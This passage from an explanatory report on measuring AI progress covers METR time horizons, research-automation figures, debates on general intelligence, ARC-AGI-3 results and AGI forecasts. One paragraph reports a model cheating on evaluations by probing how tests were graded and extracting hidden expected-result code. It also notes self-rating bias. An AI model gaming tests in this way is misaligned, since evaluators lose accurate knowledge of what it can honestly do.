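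Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, explains. Automatic checks and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. For each model, METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is

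p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p(t) is one half. Like the curves behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is a version of the Elo formula.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) on METR's original set of tasks. METR put its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. At 27 minutes the chance of success is 0.8, so (27/289)^b equals 0.25 and b is about 0.585. The formula then gives the chance of success on tasks of other lengths.

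| Time a skilled person needs | (t/h)^b | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.40 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.35 | 43% |
| 24 hours | 2.56 | 28% |

The middle column gives the odds of failure, which rise by only half each time the task doubles in length. The model fails at more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, but it should complete more than two fifths of tasks that take a person a full working day.

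Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low bar and that a graph built on it does not address reliability. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 supports him, since it puts 99 per cent success at tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because it stretches the curve far beyond the two points used here. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Still, a 50 per cent horizon is of little use to anyone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time.

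The 50 per cent success rate that defines a horizon is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon on the original tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks GPT-5 does reliably can choose those and succeed much more than half the time.

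A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. People often confuse this with how long an agent can run unattended. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from a careers charity, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours while building an office chat application. METR had put the horizon of that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two hours. Both figures can be right, because the first is the model's running time on one showcase project and the second is based on human working time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

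### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of those results and two later ones.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
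| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

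The first five values in the table date from January 2026. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The table's values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably slightly too high. The error makes little difference to the trend, because 20 per cent equals about six weeks of progress at the pace of recent years.

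The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on where the trend starts and which set of tasks it uses.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
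| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row is the least affected by the new tasks because METR did not test the earliest models on them and kept their old values. In the other rows, the new tasks made progress look faster because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. It prefers the enlarged set but does not claim that the trend is independent of the choice of tasks.

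The choice of starting year matters even more. Extending METR's trend with an 89-day doubling time gives 17-fold growth in horizons over a year, while extending its 196-day trend gives less than fourfold. The trend since 2023 seems the safest of the three because it leaves out the very weak models of 2019 and 2020, and because METR gave a range for it, from 107 to 161 days. METR published no range for the trend since 2024. Press reports often give a doubling time of four months, which is close to the trend since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes that figure to the original graph, but the original figure was seven months.

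All these figures assume that each doubling is an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time, using a more flexible curve. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' time horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in that period probably reflects the tasks more than the models. This does not explain the growth since then, which has all been above one hour.

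### Why the scale stops at 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of them, and the lengths of the others are estimates. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its abilities end. Its estimate therefore has a range of 5 to 66 hours. A few more successes or failures on long tasks could move the estimate by many hours.

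METR attached its warning about values over 16 hours in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus replies that the tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if models must succeed 80 or 95 per cent of the time. He is right about the 80 per cent horizon, which is about four hours for the same model. But requiring a higher success rate only postpones the problem, because the tasks will eventually be too easy for a model that keeps improving.

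Cheating has also made measurement harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to discover how the tests would mark the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected result. The horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for tasks it avoided, but counting them as failures may hide an ability to do those tasks honestly.

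By September METR was using a small number of demanding tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five of them over ten business days, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, which can't be determined from a single time horizon.

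METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks that are far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The long horizons therefore hold for work that a computer can mark, and nobody has shown that they extend to other work.

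### Agents in actual research work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences. A computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin also complains that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. That would affect the horizons more than their growth. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length.

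AI companies have begun to publish figures based on real tasks from their own research. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents succeeded more often at tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March at tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at that modest level of reliability therefore more than doubled in seven months. Success rates varied widely by task, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

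In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam applies a stricter standard, 80 per cent success, and calculates that agents meet it only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's results to newer models are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extending METR's trend would predict.

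Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how quickly people complete the tasks. METR compares its tasks to those given to a new employee or freelancer with no previous knowledge of the project. An expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. Dividing Naam's gaps by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. The slow growth is harder to explain. OpenAI's and Naam's findings are compatible if agents have become better at long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones, as the gentle slope of METR's curves suggests. People also choose what to give an agent, and if they give better agents harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve.

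In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of measure in a post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, so leading is closer to Feng and colleagues' consultant or approver level than to full autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model that consistently gives Claude too much credit would inflate the 26 per cent but could still detect a real increase. Outsiders cannot tell how large any bias is, or whether it stayed the same over those months.

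According to 80,000 Hours, METR estimated in an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that percentage from the public version, so readers have to take it largely on trust. The speed-up also doesn't directly measure autonomy, because closely supervised agents can speed up research too.

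### How much people let agents do

Usage records are a closer measure of the autonomy that people grant to AI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures for how long its agents work. Their daily total per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, with a working day defined as eight hours of continuous operation. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

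A person who directs 16 agents cannot follow each one step by step, so these researchers must be granting them considerable autonomy. But the hours do not measure how long any one agent ran before somebody checked its work. Four agents that stop for instructions every ten minutes can accumulate as many hours as one that works through the night. OpenAI's researchers are also unusual users. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, which few other employers would pay.

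In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure of how much autonomy a wider group of users gives Claude. The company had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how much freedom the user had allowed and whether Claude had succeeded. As in METR's tests, Claude was less likely to succeed at tasks that would take a person longer. Like the research index, this evidence is limited because Claude was rating its own conversations.

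### Why driverless cars spread more slowly

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. His forecast was extreme, but Stanford's 2016 panel had also expected self-driving vehicles to be common soon. Its successor reported in 2021 that this had not happened.

Some cars had nevertheless reached a high level of autonomy before software agents did. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Such a service is at SAE's level 4, because the cars need no driver but operate only within set boundaries. GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, could only continue a piece of text. Coding agents later spread faster than driverless taxis, going from novelty to routine use in about two years. By mid-2025, almost five years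 after its public opening, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in parts of five American urban areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Cars with nobody in the driver's seat can still get human help. When a Waymo car cannot work out how to pass an obstruction, it can send a query to remote staff, who advise it but do not steer. The chief executive of Cruise, a rival service owned by General Motors, said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors later gave up the business.

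Waymo's own comparisons, which covered tens of millions of miles by 2025, show far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. Deaths are too rare for such a comparison to tell us much. American drivers kill about one person every 80 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, they would have about a 5 per cent chance (e^−3) of covering 240 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need to cover roughly that distance without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were safer, and it would have to start again after a major change to the software. By contrast, METR's tests of a language model involve about a thousand runs, which in principle take a day.

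Standards of reliability differ just as much. A coding agent that succeeds half the time can be worth using, because automatic tests catch many of its failures and a programmer can discard the rest. A taxi that completed 99.9 per cent of its ten-mile trips without a crash would crash once every 10,000 miles, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. That success rate would be extraordinary on METR's tasks, but the taxi would crash about fifty times as often as a human driver.

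Coding agents can also practise more easily, since a computer can check their work. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which both have this advantage. A driving system can practise in a simulator, but often not on the most dangerous situations, which the designers may not have recorded or thought to include. It also has to deal with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who react to what it does, whereas METR's tasks involve no other agents.

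Level 3 is awkward for cars because a car in moving traffic can wait only seconds for a person to respond, and stopping may itself be dangerous. The equivalent arrangement is ordinary for coding agents, which can usually stop when they get stuck and wait hours for an answer.

Permission is also harder to get for self-driving cars than for software agents. An employer can decide in an afternoon to let an agent edit its code unattended. A robotaxi company needs approval from public authorities, who have to consider people who never agreed to take part, and it can lose that approval after one serious accident, as Cruise did. Software agents lose much of their advantage when they can send payments or change a live database, because nobody can simply discard mistakes made there.

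## Does success at separate tasks show that general ability is coming?

AI systems in late 2026 can do far more tasks than those of 2016, and can work longer without help. It makes sense to extend that trend to a machine that can do everything a person can, but only if gains in narrow skill are also steps towards general ability. Some critics of AI have denied for decades that they are. One reply is that the methods behind narrow successes are general even when the systems are not. Another is that enough narrow systems could together do most of what a general one would. Since 2019 researchers have also had a test of how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks, and the best scores on its latest version rose sharply in 2026.

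### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the assumption the "first-step fallacy". In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he described it as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

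A monkey that climbs a taller tree gets closer to the moon, but it can never get there by climbing. Similarly, decades of progress at chess did not bring chess programs any closer to playing checkers.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) listed the belief that success at separate tasks is a first step toward general ability as the first of four fallacies. She partly blamed these fallacies for the field's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment. Her examples of supposed first steps were Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Deep Blue supports her case, but GPT-3 now looks like a poor example, since developers built today's general-purpose models on its method of pretraining. Her objection is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, a warning the White House report also gave in 2016, but it doesn't help predict which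 first steps will lead to general ability.

Dreyfus and Mitchell both thought common sense was the main obstacle. For Mitchell, this includes infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, lacked common sense because the specialists who wrote the rules relied on knowledge they weren't aware of having. Mitchell argued that neural networks have a related weakness. They often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that produce correct answers on a test for the wrong reasons and fail elsewhere.

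The other fallacies Mitchell lists are about how people misjudge intelligence. One is to assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. Another is to give programs and tests flattering names, so that a high score on a "reading comprehension" test is mistaken for the ability to read. The last is to think that intelligence has nothing to do with having a body. Mitchell's own view of what is hard for machines has only partly held up. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges. Chatbots could hold a conversation within two years, but robots could not fold laundry by 2022, the date researchers had forecast.

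### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a more precise way to separate narrow success from general ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, quotes him as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. In simplified form, his measure is

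intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Priors are what the system had before it encountered the task, including any knowledge its programmers built in. Experience is what it has learned from since then. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the final test differ from those it has already dealt with. The average covers a stated range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope.

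A traditional chess engine has more skill than any human player, but its programmers supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge, so its priors are very large. It also can't learn new games, however long it runs. AlphaZero's training method has much smaller priors and can learn several games, but it needed billions of positions to master chess. If two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, but one needs a thousand times as much prior knowledge and experience, that one scores a thousand times lower on Chollet's measure.

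Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because Chollet's definition measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and no general procedure can find that length. A practical test can instead use tasks that require only knowledge everybody has, and can give the system very little practice.

The definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, although it accepts that it is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system could outperform an educated adult at tasks requiring a lot of knowledge and still do very badly on Chollet's test. An employer who needs contracts checked may not care how many contracts the system had to read first. But efficient learning matters a great deal when a job is new or changes often, because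 there may be little material to practise on.

### General methods and combined services

The best-known case for the opposite view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues that over 70 years, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods based on human knowledge. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, found the same pattern first in computer chess, then in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding into a program, which helped at first but then held it back, until someone overtook them with search or learning on a much larger scale.

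If Sutton is right, Deep Blue could be a step towards something broader even though it only played chess, because researchers could apply what they learned about search and computing power to other problems. AlphaZero fits his argument better, though, because Deep Blue relied not only on the "massive, deep search" that Sutton described but also on a great deal of chess knowledge that people had supplied.

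Sutton's examples show that the same methods can produce many narrow systems, but not that they will produce a general one. Language models are better evidence that these methods will produce a general system, although the models fit his lesson imperfectly. Their developers use enormous amounts of computation, but much of it goes into learning from text that records what people already knew. Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have discovered. Chollet largely agrees with him on this.

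In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needs a single general system. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general ability belongs to a whole collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation or engineering design. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when a customer needs something that no existing one provides.

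Drexler argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks bit by bit. Because AI research consists of human tasks, he concludes that these advances will gradually automate it too, and that the collection will grow as each improvement makes the next service easier to build. His first claim is an assumption, and most of the dispute about general AI is over whether it is true.

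Drexler also separated learning from competence, as Chollet did, but he drew a different conclusion. A translation system can be excellent without learning anything while it translates, because its developers train it beforehand. He therefore saw no need for each system to learn efficiently, as long as the development process could keep producing new skills.

Drexler's model fits part of what has happened. Language models now use search engines, calculators and chess engines, and companies use AI to develop AI. But the most widely used systems are broader than you would expect from his emphasis on specialised services, because one pretrained model can be cheaper than a separate system for each task. This weakens his claim that general agents would offer little extra value, though it does not refute him, since he allowed for broad services.

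### Grid puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, to test how well a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, the first grid in each of three pairs contains blue outlines. In the second grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and those with gaps are unchanged. The solver then gets a new grid with several unfamiliar outlines and has to produce the correct result, cell by cell.

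A person needs no special knowledge to solve this puzzle beyond what "inside" and "outside" mean. The puzzles use only basic ideas about objects, shapes, movement and purpose, so extra schooling helps little. Memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much either, because each one has a different rule.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the latest version of the test, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved only about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did badly until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A harder second version followed in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent.

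*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this research, analyzed systems' costs and found that those with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The 2020 winner had reached its score largely by brute force, the kind of success Chollet wanted the test to exclude.

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, also came to suspect that leading models had been trained on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the colours as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which number meant which colour. Yet in its written reasoning, the model matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC-AGI material, but not that Google set out to raise its score. A developer could also use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the correct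 solutions. A high score would then depend less on learning a new rule during the test.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players can press a few keys or select a cell. They get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

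The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for that level is (h/a)², with a cap for very fast solutions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, totalling 15. If an AI completes only the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline, each of those levels scores (1/2)², or 0.25, and the whole game scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10 per cent. At the human baseline, the same three levels would earn 40 per cent. An AI can therefore complete some levels and still get a very low score because it took far too many actions.

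The foundation states that humans can solve all of the games, but it tried each game on ten people and kept those that at least two of them finished. An average person would therefore fail some of the games.

The best model at release scored 0.50 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for Astra, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a game and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the Standard score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

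| Model and setting | What it could carry forward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | its written replies | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | its own notes (Standard) | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | its own notes (Standard) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | hidden reasoning and compressed history (Provider Adapter) | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to "none" | the same (Provider Adapter) | 96.7% |

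Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, including one by TNW, as it later acknowledged. That comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better memory. OpenAI had already shown in July that memory mattered for Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official list got past the first level, while Sol completed all six when it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

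The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies or measuring progress since March. It may understate what Astra can do, though, because a human player also remembers why they made their last move. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, listed memory among the new abilities the games would require, so deciding what to write down is arguably part of the test.

The Provider Adapter still differs greatly from software written for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University, designed with three of the public games in mind, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter has general memory features and helped across the whole set of hidden games.

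### What the games do and do not measure

Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people did. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to win. This is the strongest evidence so far that a general-purpose model can learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. Unlike AlphaZero, Astra had no practice at any of the games beforehand.

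However, counting actions leaves out much of what Chollet's formula includes, such as the model's reasoning between moves and everything it learned in training. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, although the hidden games were deliberately made different from the 25 public ones. Astra was also much less efficient than people by cost. Its best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

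ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, two of the features that make chess easier than arranging a business trip. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a similar concern about the earlier grid tasks, which may measure an aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The jump in scores is therefore good evidence that AI can do things it has not practised, but weak evidence that it can handle open-ended work.

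### What LeCun and Marcus still maintain

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the physical world to predict the effects of its actions, and that learning to predict text does not provide one.

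In ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behaved, recorded their rules in its notes and planned several moves ahead. This is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that such systems cannot model a new environment or plan in it. But a small grid that waits for the player's next move is much simpler than a kitchen, so the results do not count against LeCun's claim about the physical world. The slow progress of household robots is consistent with that claim.

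The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a different objection. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises his view that reliable AI must combine learning from data with systematic structure, meaning rules and parts that can be recombined in new ways. He argues that methods based only on data are fundamentally limited in their ability to do this. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that in September he also disputed that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's results give him no reason to change his mind about that.

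Both sides can find support in how Astra played. It invented a compact notation for objects, coordinates and planned moves, which resembles the structure that Marcus says is necessary. In another test, where a harness let it run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict where guards would move. Yet ARC Prize had not given Astra the notation, and Astra used it without outside tools. If its developers did not build in a separate system for handling symbols, training alone can produce more of this structure than Marcus expected. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* had cited neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC tasks as support for an argument similar to Marcus's, and that support is now much weaker.

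### Where the predictions differ

If Dreyfus and Mitchell are right, scores can keep rising while systems still fail in ordinary situations that require common sense, and more training of the same kind will not fix this. A long stall despite growing computing power would support them. They would be wrong if such training kept reducing these failures in work that nobody had prepared the systems for.

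Chollet's theory implies that systems that learn unfamiliar games efficiently should also learn unfamiliar jobs with little practice, and that their scores on such games should predict how quickly they learn those jobs better than their exam scores do. If models that excel at ARC-AGI-3 still need vast amounts of training material for each new kind of work, then either the games are a poor measure of learning efficiency or learning efficiency matters less than Chollet thinks.

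Sutton's lesson implies that hand-built aids will lose their value as computing power grows. Harnesses with strategies for particular games should become unnecessary, and systems with the kind of built-in rules Marcus recommends should fall behind systems that learn their own. A lasting advantage for built-in human knowledge would be evidence against Sutton's lesson.

Of the four models, only Drexler's predicts that AI could cover most human work without any single system being able to do it all. Companies would then gain little by replacing a collection of limited services with one general agent. AI has begun to automate AI research, as Drexler expected, but the leading companies are using general-purpose models for much of this work, which he did not think they would need.

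## What do forecasters expect by the mid-2030s?

Forecasts of when AI will match people at all cognitive work range from the late 2020s to after 2050. They differ partly because some forecasters mean a system that can run AI research, while others mean one that outperforms almost every office worker. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development and how quickly employers will adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models under human direction, points out that the field has no resolved forecasts on the main question, so none of its methods has a track record there.

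### Asking researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey three times and published the latest round in September 2026. The table combines results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 2023 round, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site.

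| Year of survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for every task (HLMI) moved 19 years closer in eight years. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. The two columns still contradict each other, but the gap has shrunk from 77 years to 56. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later dates to the time employers would need to adopt the machines. That cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers were estimating when occupations would become automatable, not when anyone would automate them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explicitly instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when estimating the date for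 HLMI.

The answers in the latest survey are also older than its publication date. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, when the best model could complete programming tasks that took a person about 40 minutes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By February 2026 the figure had risen to 12 hours. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey found its sample.

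The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a different group, a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and the year 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters gave the same chance and the year 2047.

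The experts put a 25 per cent chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century, a condition that headlines tend to omit. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does arrive this century gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The typical expert would therefore consider AGI more likely than not by some year between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions, but they imply a chance below one in five by the mid-2030s.

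The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that outperformed nearly all accountants and lawyers but only the average therapist would not qualify. HLMI is harder in one respect, because it includes physical tasks such as folding laundry. AI Impacts' respondents still expected it eight years sooner, so the two groups disagree about more than definitions.

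Forecasters expect AGI much sooner under a looser definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought such a system already existed and another 44 per cent expected one within five years. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, but the 22 per cent figure illustrates a problem with the term. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, says in HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that "AGI" made sense when AI systems were very limited and played chess and Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general.

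### The fine print on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts of future events, which anyone can submit. Its questions include detailed conditions for deciding whether an event has happened. Two long-running questions are about general AI. One is when "the first weakly general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and the other is when "the first general AI system" will be.

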